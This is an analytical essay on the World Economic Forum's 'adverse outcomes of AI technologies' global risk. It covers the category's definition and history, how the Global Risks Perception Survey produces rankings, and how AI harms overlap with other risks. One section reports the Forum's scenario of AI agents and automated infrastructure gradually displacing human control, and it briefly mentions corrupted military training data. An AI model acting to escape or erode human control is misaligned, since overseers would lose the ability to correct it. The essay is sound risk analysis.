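# "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a ten-year global risk: what experts mean by it and how it is measured

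## What is the category "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", and where does it come from?

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is one of 33 global risks that the World Economic Forum asks leaders and specialists to rate every year. The Forum, a non-profit organisation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, has published a *Global Risks Report* every year since 2006. In the *Global Risks Report 2026*, respondents ranked the AI category 30th for severity over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk on the list.

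The ranks come from the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS), which the Forum sends to its own network in business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society. For the 2026 report, the Forum collected responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and kept 1,302. The ranks published in January 2026 therefore reflect opinion from late summer 2025, and AI changes quickly. The survey covers three time frames: the current year (2026), the next two years (to 2028) and the next ten (to 2036). For the two longer ones, respondents score the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranks the risks by their average score.

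The World Economic Forum counts an event or condition as a "global risk" if it could harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". Harm to any one of these is enough, and the word "condition" means that slow deterioration counts as well as sudden shocks. The Forum does not put a number on "significant". The threshold was lower in its *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), where harm to "several countries or industries" was enough. The present wording dates from the following year.

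The Forum sorts the 33 risks into five groups: nine economic, eight societal, six environmental, six technological and four geopolitical. The AI category is in the technological group, along with frontier technologies other than AI, cyber insecurity, misinformation and disinformation, censorship and surveillance, and online harms.

### The definition

Appendix A of the 2026 report defines the category in a single sentence, as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities" that might affect individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies. The definition includes generative AI in parentheses, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video.

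Because the category covers harms whether "intended or unintended", it combines problems that people who work on AI safety usually treat separately. It includes both a fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account and a hospital that accidentally causes harm by buying a faulty triage system, although the remedies have little in common.

Because the definition's list of victims uses "and/or", harm to individuals alone is enough to qualify. The list omits governments, political institutions and humanity as a whole, even though the Forum's chapter on AI in the same report covers labour markets, societies and global security. The wording doesn't exclude a war that AI helped to start or a loss of human control over AI systems, but a respondent worried about either would have to count it as harm to individuals or economies.

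The definition also has no threshold of its own. By contrast, "economic downturn" requires near-zero or slow global growth for several years, or an outright contraction, and misinformation has to shift public opinion "in a significant way". AI harms only have to meet the general threshold for any global risk, which is to affect a significant share of GDP, population or natural resources. In principle, respondents should read the AI definition together with the general one and picture only harms on that scale, but it is doubtful that many do so while filling in up to 66 severity scores (33 risks, two horizons).

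The Forum also doesn't explain how AI would lead to harm. It gives the cause only as "advances", whereas for natural resource shortages it names causes such as overexploitation, climate change and poor infrastructure.

The AI definition is one of nine, out of 33, that give no examples. The remaining 24 contain an open list introduced by some version of "not limited to". For most of the other eight without examples, the omission hardly matters, because inflation or debt is fairly recognisable without them. The neighbouring definition, on frontier technologies, has almost identical wording to the AI one but also mentions brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering and quantum computing.

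Two respondents can both give AI a 6 while one is thinking of mass unemployment and the other of autonomous weapons, and neither has misread the question. The rank is decent evidence of how worried the respondents are about AI, but much weaker evidence of what worries them, especially because several AI harms would fit equally well under other items on the list.

### From "technological advances" to AI

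AI appeared in the World Economic Forum's reports for years before it had an item of its own. *Understanding the Technology Risks Landscape*, a chapter of the 2017 edition, notes that emerging technology was already a "risk in focus" in 2015, partly because of ethical dilemmas around AI and biotechnology. The 2017 survey included questions on 12 emerging technologies, and respondents scored the benefits well above the negative consequences. However, the Forum's *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017) reported that respondents thought AI and robotics had both the highest potential for negative consequences and the greatest need for better governance.

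AI still had no entry of its own in the main ranking. It fell under a broader item, which the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2018* (2018) called "adverse consequences of technological advances". The links respondents drew between risks partly show what they had in mind. The Oxford Martin School's *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018), a summary of that edition, noted that the pair they connected most often was this item and high structural unemployment or underemployment, meaning a lack of work caused by lasting changes in the economy. The association with jobs therefore existed well before the AI category.

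By 2022 the name had become "adverse outcomes of technological advances", with AI first in a short list of examples. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) called it "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies" and again listed AI first, ahead of brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geo-engineering, quantum computing and the metaverse. Survey respondents ranked it last of 32 risks over two years and 18th over ten. The survey closed on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

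The World Economic Forum made adverse outcomes of AI technologies a separate item in its next survey, which ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023 and fed into the *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). In the technical appendix, the Forum says it "split out" the item from frontier technologies, but it gives no reason. The most obvious explanation is the arrival of ChatGPT between the two surveys. The new definition's explicit mention of generative AI supports this explanation, but this is an inference. The Forum has not changed the definition's wording since.

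| Report | Item covering AI | Risks on the list | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 32 | 32nd | 18th |
| 2024 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 34 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 33 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 33 | 30th | 5th |

Without AI, the frontier technologies item ranked last of 34 risks over two years and 24th over ten in the 2024 report, and last of 33 and 25th in the 2026 report. This suggests that AI accounted for much of the long-term concern behind the old item's 18th place, and that quantum computing and the other technologies lowered its ranking.

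The move from 18th to 6th doesn't measure how much more people worried about AI after ChatGPT, because the Forum changed the rest of the list at the same time. It removed three items about failures of governance, all of which had ranked above frontier technologies on the ten-year list, and added seven new risks. The question, the competing risks and the technology all changed within twelve months, and their effects can't be separated using the published ranks.

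The category's rankings are easier to compare from 2024 onwards, and they have changed little. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025), the first chapter of that year's report, noted that the category had slipped from 29th to 31st in the two-year ranking and warned against complacency because the field was changing so fast. The ten-year rank did not change that year. It rose from 6th to 5th in 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean that concern about AI grew. Natural resource shortages fell from 4th to 6th, which also moved misinformation and disinformation up a place.

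In the 2026 report, AI rose 25 places between the two-year and the ten-year list. This was the largest climb of any risk, but only one place more than that of biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse, which rose from 26th to 2nd. The severity score for biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse also worsened more than that of any other risk, including AI.

### Likelihood, impact and expected harm

What is it that respondents rank when they rank "severity"? The answer depends on three ideas that are easy to run together.

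Likelihood is the probability that something happens within a given period. Impact is how much damage it does if it happens. Expected harm is the damage multiplied by the probability. Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of costing the world $200 billion over the next decade, and another has a 1% chance of costing $10 trillion. The first ranks far higher by likelihood and the second far higher by impact, but they tie on expected harm, at $100 billion each.

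For a category with many possible outcomes, expected harm is a sum. If the outcomes do not overlap, and outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and does damage *hᵢ*, then

expected harm = *p₁h₁* + *p₂h₂* + *p₃h₃* + …

The AI category is an extreme case of this. It includes outcomes that are almost certain and modest in scale, such as more convincing fraud, and outcomes that many people think improbable but that would be ruinous. The most probable outcome, the worst outcome and the weighted average can therefore differ greatly. A respondent who has to choose one number from 1 to 7 must base it on one of the three, knowingly or not.

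The Forum's survey asks for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, which could mean either the impact if the risk materialises or the expected impact after allowing for the chance that it never does. The technical appendix of the 2024 report suggests the first reading, since it explains severity in terms of effects on populations, the economy or environmental resources. But a glossary entry in the same report describes severity as "likelihood or impact", which matches neither reading.

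The 2018 survey asked respondents to rate likelihood separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* no longer included that rating, and respondents instead chose nine risks and ranked them by potential damage. The survey added the 1-to-7 severity scores a year later. So AI as a separate item has never had a likelihood rating, and nobody can work one out from the published ranks.

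The nearest thing is the question about the current year, in which respondents choose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale". In the 2026 report, AI came 8th on this question, its first appearance in that top ten, but 30th in the same survey's two-year ranking. These results can be compatible because the two rankings are calculated differently. Only 4% of respondents, roughly fifty people, chose AI for the current year. A small group with a strong conviction can lift a risk to 8th place when each respondent has a single vote, but may barely move it when the Forum averages everyone's scores.

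Likelihood also depends on the period considered. An event with a 2% chance of happening in any one year has about a 4% chance of happening within two years and an 18% chance within ten. A longer period therefore raises the expected harm of almost any risk, and in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) all 33 risks scored worse over ten years than over two. Because a longer period tends to raise every score, a risk moves up the ranking only if its score rises more than those of other risks. For adverse outcomes of AI to move from 30th to 5th, respondents must expect them to become much more likely, or much more damaging, than they are now.

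The Forum offers two explanations for the low two-year rank. Respondents may see AI risks as "still relatively distant", or they may see them as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. Under the first explanation, 30th place means that respondents expect little to go badly wrong by 2028. Under the second, a good deal of their short-term concern about AI is counted under other risks higher up the list.

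## How does the survey turn opinions into a ten-year rank?

The Forum averages the severity scores for each risk and sorts the 33 averages, which puts "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" fifth. This calculation is simple, but it is harder to establish what respondents thought they were scoring and whether the gaps between the averages are large enough to be meaningful.

### From 1,564 responses to a list

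According to an appendix to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, the Forum received 1,564 responses in six weeks and kept 1,302. A response had to take at least two minutes and include at least one answer beyond personal details. The Forum also removed repeat submissions, which it detected through browser cookies, and partial responses that matched a complete one in IP address and personal details.

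These filters catch duplicates and people who clicked straight through, but they don't test whether respondents thought carefully about their answers. Someone who answered the opening question and then left still counts as one of the 1,302 respondents.

That opening question asked which one risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Respondents then rated severity, and 1,105 people rated at least one risk over at least one time horizon. The number who rated AI over ten years is therefore at most 1,105 and probably a little lower. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023*, 1,086 people gave two-year ratings but only 999 gave ten-year ones. A similar drop in 2025 would leave about 1,010.

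Only the ends of the severity scale have labels, "low" for 1 and "high" for 7, so each respondent decides what a 4 or a 5 means. The World Economic Forum then averages the ratings, giving each equal weight regardless of the respondent's field or country.

The later questions, on how risks trigger one another and what might reduce them, do not affect the ranking. Many people had dropped out by then, and only 738 answered the question about reducing risks.

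### Who answered

Some 38% of respondents came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and about 10% each from governments and international organisations. Europe accounted for 37%, and Europe and Northern America together for 56%, compared with 7% for Southern Asia and 6% for Sub-Saharan Africa. Six in ten respondents were men, and just over half were 50 or older.

Respondents did not need to know anything about AI. The World Economic Forum recorded each person's area of expertise, but its published profile of respondents covers only gender, age, region and type of organisation. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the ratings behind AI's ten-year score of 5.28 came from people who build or study AI systems.

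The sample isn't random either. As IFLScience remarked about the previous edition, the Forum surveys only people who are "in" with it. The appendix gives the number of responses but not the number of invitations, so the response rate is unknown. If people who worry about global risks are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about them, the scores will overstate concern even within the Forum's own network.

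An earlier survey offers some evidence of how much the choice of panel matters. For Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021), 219 scientists rated the Forum's list of 35 risks on the same scales the Forum had used. They rated all but two of the risks higher in both likelihood and impact than the Forum's respondents had, but the order of the risks was fairly similar in both groups.

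This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the ranking depends less than the scores on who is on the panel. I wouldn't rely on it much for AI, because AI had no item of its own on that list and the scientists' expertise was concentrated in environmental risks. The organisers had invited members of an observatory on the social impacts of AI and digital technology, but only 4% of them responded.

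The rank of some individual risks depends heavily on who answers. In the 2025 survey, respondents under 30 placed biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards 10th over ten years, while the whole sample placed them 20th. Only 139 respondents were under 30, so part of that gap may be chance. But the Forum doesn't weight its sample to keep its make-up constant, so such a risk could rise in a year with more young respondents even if nobody changed their mind.

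### One score for likelihood and damage

The ambiguity of "likely impact (severity)" is fairly recent, because for many years the Forum asked about likelihood and impact separately. According to Zurich, an insurer and long-standing partner on earlier editions, respondents to the survey for the 2017 report rated likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 to 5. The five impact ratings stood for minimal, minor, moderate, severe and catastrophic.

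The 2021 edition was the last to collect separate ratings for likelihood and impact, by then both on scales of 1 to 5. According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), respondents judged how likely a risk was over the next decade and then how severe its impact would be "if it were to occur". The condition in the second question removed most of the ambiguity.

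| Edition | What respondents did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rated likelihood and impact separately | Likelihood 1–7, impact 1–5 |
| 2021 | Rated likelihood, then impact if the risk occurred | 1–5 for both |
| 2022 | Picked nine risks and ranked them by potential damage | 9 points for first place, 8 for second, and so on |
| 2023 to 2026 | Rated "likely impact (severity)" over two and ten years | 1–7 |

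The World Economic Forum dropped the separate ratings in autumn 2021, saying that respondents could answer "with more confidence" if they ranked the risks instead of rating them from 1 to 5.

The same belief can lead to different answers to the combined question, because it can be read in at least three ways and the instructions don't rule out any of them. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that AI does enormous damage by 2036, which they would rate 7, and a 90% chance that it does little, which they would rate 2. If the question means "how bad would it be if it happened?", the answer is 7. If it means "what is the most likely result?", the answer is 2. If it means expected harm, the answer is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5, which the respondent has to round to 2 or 3.

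This could easily change the ranking. If one respondent in ten switched from the second reading to the first, and so raised their score from 2 to 7, the average would rise by half a point. Around the middle of the ten-year list, that would move a risk up about ten places.

The same ambiguity affects every risk on the list, so some of it cancels out when the Forum compares them, but it affects some risks more than others. Extreme weather is certain to occur over the next ten years, so it matters little whether a respondent allows for the chance that it won't. It matters a lot for AI, whose possible outcomes range from routine fraud to catastrophe.

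The scientists' survey rated likelihood and impact separately. Sustainability in the Digital Age found that digital inequality and digital power concentration were among the ten most likely risks but not the ten most damaging. Weapons of mass destruction ranked last for likelihood but sixth for impact. A single severity score might have put all of these risks close together, hiding which were likely and which were damaging.

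The Forum has some reason not to ask how likely "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" are. AI is already certain to have some adverse outcomes, so a likelihood rating would be close to meaningless. Such a rating is informative only if the question names a specific harm of a specific size. Restoring the old format would help with a risk like interstate war, but for AI the Forum would first have to split the category into specific harms.

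In the survey for its 2025 report, the World Economic Forum asked anyone who gave a risk a 7 which aspects of it particularly worried them. The description of the latest survey doesn't mention this question. If it had been included, about 300 people would have explained why they gave AI a 7.

### The ratings behind 3.50 and 5.28

For a few of the 33 risks, including AI, the World Economic Forum publishes the full spread of ratings. This is how respondents scored AI, in per cent:

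| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over two years | 6 | 22 | 26 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 3.50 |
| Over ten years | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 22 | 23 | 28 | 5.28 |

For the two-year outlook, just over half of respondents chose a score below the midpoint of 4, and only 9% chose 6 or 7. For the ten-year outlook, about half chose 6 or 7, and 7 was the most common answer. The high ten-year average therefore does not come from a small alarmed minority. Most people who rated AI expect it to do much more harm by 2036 than by 2028.

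The scale also stops at 7, so someone who expects a painful decade for office workers and someone who expects human extinction may both choose 7 and count equally in the average. With 28% of answers at the top of the scale, people's fears could vary a lot in ways the score doesn't measure.

The standard deviation measures how widely the individual scores are spread around the average. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from the average, weight it by the share of people who gave that score, add up the results and take the square root. The standard deviation is about 1.6 for the ten-year ratings and about 1.5 for the two-year ratings. It would be 2 if respondents were spread evenly over all seven scores. Respondents therefore disagree quite a lot about AI, even though most are on the worried side.

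The standard error says how much the average itself would vary if the Forum repeated the survey with new random samples of the same size. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents:

standard error = 1.6 / √1,105 ≈ 0.05

With 1,010 respondents instead of 1,105, the standard error is still 0.05. Two standard errors on each side, the usual rule of thumb for 95% confidence, gives a range of about 5.18 to 5.38.

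### How much is one place worth?

AI ranked 5th over ten years, with an average score of 5.28. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tariffs, sanctions and similar economic weapons against each other, ranked 19th with 4.57. The 0.71-point gap spans 14 places, an average of about 0.05 points per place, which is roughly the same as the standard error.

A risk's average score rises by 0.05 points if 55 of the 1,105 respondents each score it one point higher. That small change of opinion is enough to move the risk one place in a ranking that newspapers report around the world.

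A comparison of two risks within one year has to allow for uncertainty in both averages and for the fact that the same people scored both. If a person's scores for the two risks were unrelated, and both sets of scores were about equally spread, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07. It is smaller if people who score one risk high tend to score the other high too, which seems likely. Two standard errors are then roughly 0.1, or two places in the ranking. Allowing for sampling error alone, AI, which ranked fifth, could be anywhere from about third to seventh.

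Comparisons between years are even less precise. The World Economic Forum reports that 780 people rated severity in the previous survey. If their scores for AI were as spread out as the latest ones, and the two samples were independent, the year-to-year change in the average has a standard error of about 0.075. The change would have to reach about 0.15 points, or three places at the average spacing between ranks, to be distinguishable from sampling error.

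AI's move from 6th to 5th therefore can't show whether worry about AI increased or decreased in the Forum's network, but it does support the finding that AI stayed near the top of the ten-year list. Respondents also rated AI 0.71 points above geoeconomic confrontation, which includes tariffs and sanctions, over ten years. That gap is at least ten standard errors, so chance in the sampling does not explain it.

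The standard error formula assumes a random sample, which the Forum doesn't have. It measures only random sampling error, so it misses any bias from leaving out people the Forum never invited, those who ignored the invitation, and the 197 who answered the first question but rated no risks. It also misses the effect of changes in the make-up of the sample, which grew from 909 to 1,302 respondents in a year. If business people scored AI half a point lower than everyone else, raising their share of the sample by ten percentage points would lower AI's average by 0.05, enough to move it down a place. More respondents would shrink the standard error but wouldn't fix any of these problems, so the formula's 0.05 is best read as a minimum for the real uncertainty.

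### From 30th to 5th

The difference in score between neighboring ranks varies across the list. Over two years, disruptions to critical infrastructure ranked 22nd with a score of 3.69, and AI ranked 30th with 3.50. That is a difference of 0.19 points over eight places, an average of about 0.02 per place. If AI had scored a fifth of a point higher, its two-year rank would have been around 22nd, and its rise to 5th in the ten-year ranking would have made a less striking headline, even though the opinions behind it would have been almost the same.

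The scores show the change between the two horizons better than the ranks do:

| Risk | Two-year score (rank) | Ten-year score (rank) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 3.50 (30th) | 5.28 (5th) | +1.78 |
| Societal polarization | 4.65 (3rd) | 5.12 (9th) | +0.47 |
| Economic downturn | 4.09 (11th) | 4.31 (24th) | +0.22 |

Respondents expect an economic downturn to be slightly more severe over ten years than over two, but it drops 13 places because other risks worsen by more. Scores near the bottom of the two-year list are close together, but AI's score rises by 1.78 points, more than 35 standard errors, so respondents clearly expect AI to become a more severe problem over time.

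News reports sometimes mistake this for a change over time. In a CNBC story, *Tariffs and AI's downside pose top global risks for business*, Brewer and Handley wrote that AI had moved from 30th place among short-term risks "as of last year" to fifth among long-term risks in the latest rankings. But both ranks come from the same survey, in which the same people scored risks in August and September 2025 for the periods to 2028 and to 2036. Compared with the previous year's report, AI moved up only one place on each list.

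The mistake matters because a rise from 30th to 5th within a year would mean that leaders had suddenly changed their minds about AI, perhaps after some alarming event. The survey instead found that they expect AI to become much more harmful later on, and they already expected this the year before.

### 8th for 2026, 30th for 2028

AI's 8th place for 2026 comes from counting single votes, whereas its 30th and 5th places come from averaging everyone's scores. For the two-year period, 4% of respondents gave AI a 7, the same share that chose it as the most likely crisis of 2026, but 28% gave it a 1 or a 2. Those low scores reduce the average, whereas a vote count doesn't record how little a risk worries someone.

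AI's 8th place is also rather uncertain. Geoeconomic confrontation and state-based armed conflict took 18% and 14% of the votes, and the other 31 risks split the rest. AI received 4%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point in either direction, again assuming a random sample. Cyber insecurity and inequality, in 9th and 10th place, each had 3%, and the next seven risks had 2% each. If a few dozen people had chosen differently, AI could have placed 6th or fallen outside the top ten.

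The question about current risks has also changed recently. The World Economic Forum notes that respondents to the survey for the 2024 report could select up to five current risks from a separate list of 20. Since the following year, they have chosen one risk from the full list of 33. AI's arrival in the top ten can therefore be compared with the year before, but not with earlier years.

### What executives report about their own countries

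The Forum runs a second survey, the Executive Opinion Survey (EOS), in which AI ranks much higher over two years. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business executives in 116 economies chose from a list of 34 risks the five most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country in the next two years. Executives in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam chose AI more often than any other risk.

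AI ranked in the top five risks in 20 economies. It came second in Ghana and Saudi Arabia and fourth in the United States, and it made the top five in five of the eight economies surveyed in South-Eastern Asia. It did not make the top five in the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Canada or India. It is hard to find a pattern in these results, because the 20 economies include some of the world's largest users of AI as well as Kenya and Rwanda. It also isn't obvious why German executives should see AI so differently from French ones.

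Small national samples may be part of the reason. Eleven thousand executives across 116 economies is an average of about 95 per economy. If a quarter of the executives in one economy choose a certain risk, the margin of error on that share is about plus or minus nine percentage points, enough to change the order of risks with similar shares.

The EOS and the GRPS both look two years ahead, so the time frame can't explain why AI ranks first in Germany and 30th worldwide. The surveys differ in their respondents and their subject, since a threat to one's own country need not be a threat to the world. They also differ in format. Executives in the EOS pick five risks without ranking them, so a risk can collect many votes even if everyone considers it only the fourth or fifth biggest. The World Economic Forum describes AI as the "single most important national risk" in the three countries where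 it came first, but the answers can't establish that. More executives there picked AI than any other risk, though possibly none of them thought it was the biggest.

### A fairly calm view of technology

Another result seems to conflict with the fifth-place ranking. For the first time, the Forum asked respondents to rate their outlook for each of the five groups of risks, from "calm" (a negligible risk of global catastrophes) to "stormy" (catastrophic risks looming). Only 18% expected a calm or stable technological outlook over the next ten years, compared with 32% over the next two.

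The 18% figure is the most favourable result of the five risk groups, even though it means that more than four in five respondents expected at least some instability and a moderate risk of global catastrophe. For the environment, the World Economic Forum reports that close to three-quarters expected a turbulent or stormy decade. So respondents ranked AI above 28 other global risks, but were less pessimistic about technology than about the economy, society, geopolitics or the environment.

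The two results can both be right. AI is only one of the technological risks, and others worry respondents much less. Online harms, for example, ranked 18th over ten years. The wording probably contributes too. "Adverse outcomes" directs attention only to harm, while someone asked about the outlook for technology may also think of new medicines or cheaper energy and choose a milder answer. A respondent can expect AI to do serious damage and still be fairly hopeful about technology as a whole, but the severity score records only the first opinion.

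## Which AI harms does the category contain, and which are counted under other risks?

Most of the harms people expect from AI also fit another risk on the survey's list. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, is an adverse outcome of AI, but it also fits under cyber insecurity, where the World Economic Forum lists "online fraud". AI's ten-year rank therefore depends partly on how respondents classified such harms, which the survey doesn't record.

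### Seven overlapping risks

At least seven other risks on the list include harms that AI can cause or worsen. The table gives each risk's rank, a shortened definition, and an example of an AI harm that would fit it.

| Risk | Two-year rank | Ten-year rank | What it covers | AI harm that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th | Persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely and makes people distrust facts and authority | Fake news reports that a language model writes in bulk |
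| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th | Weaknesses in digital systems that criminals or other hostile groups can exploit | AI-written malware |
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 15th | 11th | A few people, businesses or states controlling access to important resources and technologies | Two or three companies controlling the best AI models |
| State-based armed conflict | 5th | 12th | Use of force between states, or between a state and other armed groups | Weapons that select targets without human approval |
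| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13th | 14th | Lasting deterioration in job prospects or working conditions, including "displacement due to automation" | Software replacing call-centre staff |
| Censorship and surveillance | 14th | 15th | Pervasive monitoring or suppression of information that significantly infringes people's rights | Automated face recognition at protests |
| Online harms | 12th | 18th | Digital behaviour that threatens people's mental health, such as harassment and child sexual abuse | Fake nude images of classmates |

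None of these seven definitions mentions AI, although the one on unemployment mentions automation. Other risks also cover harms that AI could cause. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, the attack would count under biological, chemical or nuclear weapons (20th over ten years). An AI hiring tool that rejects applicants because they are women would fit the erosion of human rights (16th), which includes discrimination.

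The overlap arises because the Forum defines the AI category by what causes the harm, and most of the other risks by the kind of harm. A lost job counts as unemployment whether software, a tariff or a recession caused the loss. Any list that mixes causes with kinds of harm will have this overlap, so a better definition of AI wouldn't remove it.

The survey also doesn't require respondents to count each harm only once. They score every risk separately, so someone who worries about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) can give high scores to AI, misinformation and online harms. Another respondent with the same worry may score AI low because misinformation already seems to cover deepfakes, and the instructions allow both answers.

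### The scenarios in "AI at large"

"AI at large", a chapter of the World Economic Forum's 2026 report, describes the harms the Forum has in mind. These are worst-case scenarios that the Forum wrote with experts' help, and the survey's respondents neither wrote nor rated them. A total of 161 people contributed to the report as a whole, through interviews and workshops between May and November 2025. The Forum published the chapter almost four months after the survey closed. The chapter therefore shows the Forum's thinking rather than what respondents meant by their scores.

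In the labour-market scenario, which the Forum calls "jobless productivity", companies replace workers with AI as fast as they can, and governments preoccupied with international competition do little to restrain them. New kinds of work appear long after the old jobs disappear. Highly skilled workers receive most of the gains, and the jobs left for everyone else pay relatively badly. The political consequences worsen once managers and professionals lose their jobs too, because they have more influence and expect more security. The Forum imagines a "white-collar rust belt" in cities that now depend on office work. Falling incomes then reduce spending and tax revenue when governments are already paying heavily to service their debts. The chapter also cites a forecast that AI will create more jobs than it destroys by 2030, so the Forum doesn't present mass unemployment as the expected result.

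In the next scenario, people lose their sense of purpose. Governments might support unemployed people with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but money wouldn't replace the identity and social ties that work provides. The Forum worries about a "lost generation" of young people who feel they have nothing to contribute. It adds that AI companions could make people lonelier, and that deepfakes could become so common that voters no longer agree on basic facts and politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

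The Forum calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat" to societies. It describes a scenario in which AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure take over one function after another, and people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. The scenario doesn't require a sudden leap in what AI can do, but the process could speed up if companies use AI to develop better AI, until they no longer understand their own systems.

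The military scenarios include misuse and mistakes. An AI system might misidentify a threat, or an enemy might corrupt its training data. In one example, an automated early-warning system misinterprets a missile test, the other side's AI responds, and a war starts before leaders can intervene. The Forum also warns that small groups could use AI to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

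Most of these harms would fit other risks on the list. Mass unemployment, false information and war each have their own item. The main exceptions are loss of control, which no other definition covers, and loss of purpose, which only partly fits "decline in health and well-being". If respondents had counted every harm under the most specific item, the AI category would contain little more than these two and everyday failures such as faulty medical software. Many respondents probably scored AI as a whole and counted some harms twice. If they instead gave the ten-year score of 5.28 to this remainder alone, the Forum's network is remarkably worried about losing control of AI.

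### Which risks do respondents link to AI?

The survey provides some evidence of which risks respondents see as connected. The World Economic Forum showed each respondent ten of the 33 risks at random and asked them to choose, for each, up to five others it was likely to trigger. The Forum mapped the answers from 934 people as a network, leaving out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents had chosen.

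The map links AI to 13 other risks. Five are in the table above: misinformation, cyber insecurity, unemployment, censorship and surveillance, and online harms. The other eight are inequality, societal polarization, erosion of human rights, crime, geoeconomic confrontation, frontier technologies, and disruptions to supply chains and critical infrastructure. Not all 13 are effects of AI, since respondents also named AI as a consequence of frontier technologies such as quantum computing.

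Armed conflict is missing from the map, even though military AI is one of the chapter's main themes. The concentration of strategic resources and technologies is also missing, although market concentration was a focus of the Forum's 2024 discussion of AI. Armed conflict may be absent because respondents were asked what a risk is likely to trigger, and they may expect AI to make wars deadlier without expecting it to start one.

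The cut-off may also hide a fairly common opinion. Each respondent saw ten of the 33 risks, so about 283 people answered the question about AI:

934 × 10/33 ≈ 283

The Forum presumably applies the 25% cut-off to the people who saw a given risk, since only about 30% of respondents saw each one. For AI, the cut-off would then be about 71 people. Even if the sample were random, the shares would have a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The report doesn't give the shares below the cut-off, so the link from AI to armed conflict could have fallen just short or been chosen by almost nobody. The links that do appear are unlikely to be the result of random guessing, because someone who picked five of the other 32 risks at random would choose each one only 16% of the time.

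However, one risk causing another is different from two risks overlapping. If AI puts people out of work and their anger then polarizes society, one harm has led to another. A fake news story written by a language model is both an AI harm and misinformation. The map shows that respondents connect AI with misinformation, but not which risk they would count such a story under.

### Why does AI rank only 30th over two years?

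The World Economic Forum's two explanations are that respondents see AI harms as distant and that they count them under other risks. Both could be partly true, but the published results fit the first better.

The main problem with the overlap explanation is that respondents used the same list for both time horizons. If they counted AI-written falsehoods under misinformation for the period to 2028, they probably did the same for the period to 2036. Overlap can lower AI's score in both periods, but it doesn't by itself explain the 1.78-point rise between them.

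If respondents expect different harms later on, they might count today's AI harms under other risks and future ones under AI, which could explain the rise. Fraud and fake news are already common and have their own items on the list, whereas a gradual loss of control lies further ahead and has none. This explanation would combine the Forum's two, and the published results don't rule it out.

The question about 2026 gave respondents only one vote, so anyone who feared AI-written disinformation had to choose between AI and misinformation. If overlap between the categories lowers AI's rank, it should do so most on this question. Yet AI ranked much higher there than in the two-year severity ranking, where nobody had to choose. This is weak evidence against an effect from overlap, because only about fifty people voted for AI.

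Respondents' outlook for technology as a whole is more useful. The technological group includes AI, misinformation, cyber insecurity, online harms and surveillance, so it doesn't matter how a respondent divides AI harms among them. Respondents were gloomier about the whole group over ten years than over two, as the distance explanation predicts. The result doesn't cover AI harms that respondents counted under war or unemployment, because those risks belong to other groups.

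An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The Forum could give half of its respondents the usual definition of AI and the other half the same definition with an instruction to include harms from AI even if they have counted them under another risk. If the two-year score stayed near 3.50 in both groups, most respondents expect little harm from AI by 2028. If it rose sharply in the second group, the usual score leaves out AI harms that respondents count under other risks.

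The existing survey is large enough to compare two halves of its respondents. With about 550 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.09, so the Forum could detect a gap of roughly 0.18 points, which is about eight places near the bottom of the two-year list.

The Forum could also ask the 28% who scored AI 1 or 2 for the two-year horizon whether they expected little harm or had counted it under other risks. This would be cheaper, though people aren't always good at explaining their own scores. Or it could check whether respondents who scored AI low scored misinformation and cyber insecurity high. The result would be harder to interpret, because people can worry about misinformation for reasons unrelated to AI.

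### Two classifications built for AI alone

Researchers who classify only AI risks can divide them much more finely than the Forum does. *The AI risk repository* (2026) presents a database of 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, compiled by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, who are based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They found 17,288 articles in their literature search, read 91 in full and included 43, and later added 31 documents that experts recommended.

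The 1,725 entries in those documents do not represent 1,725 separate dangers. Different authors often describe the same problem in different words, or use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal information from its training data or to government surveillance.

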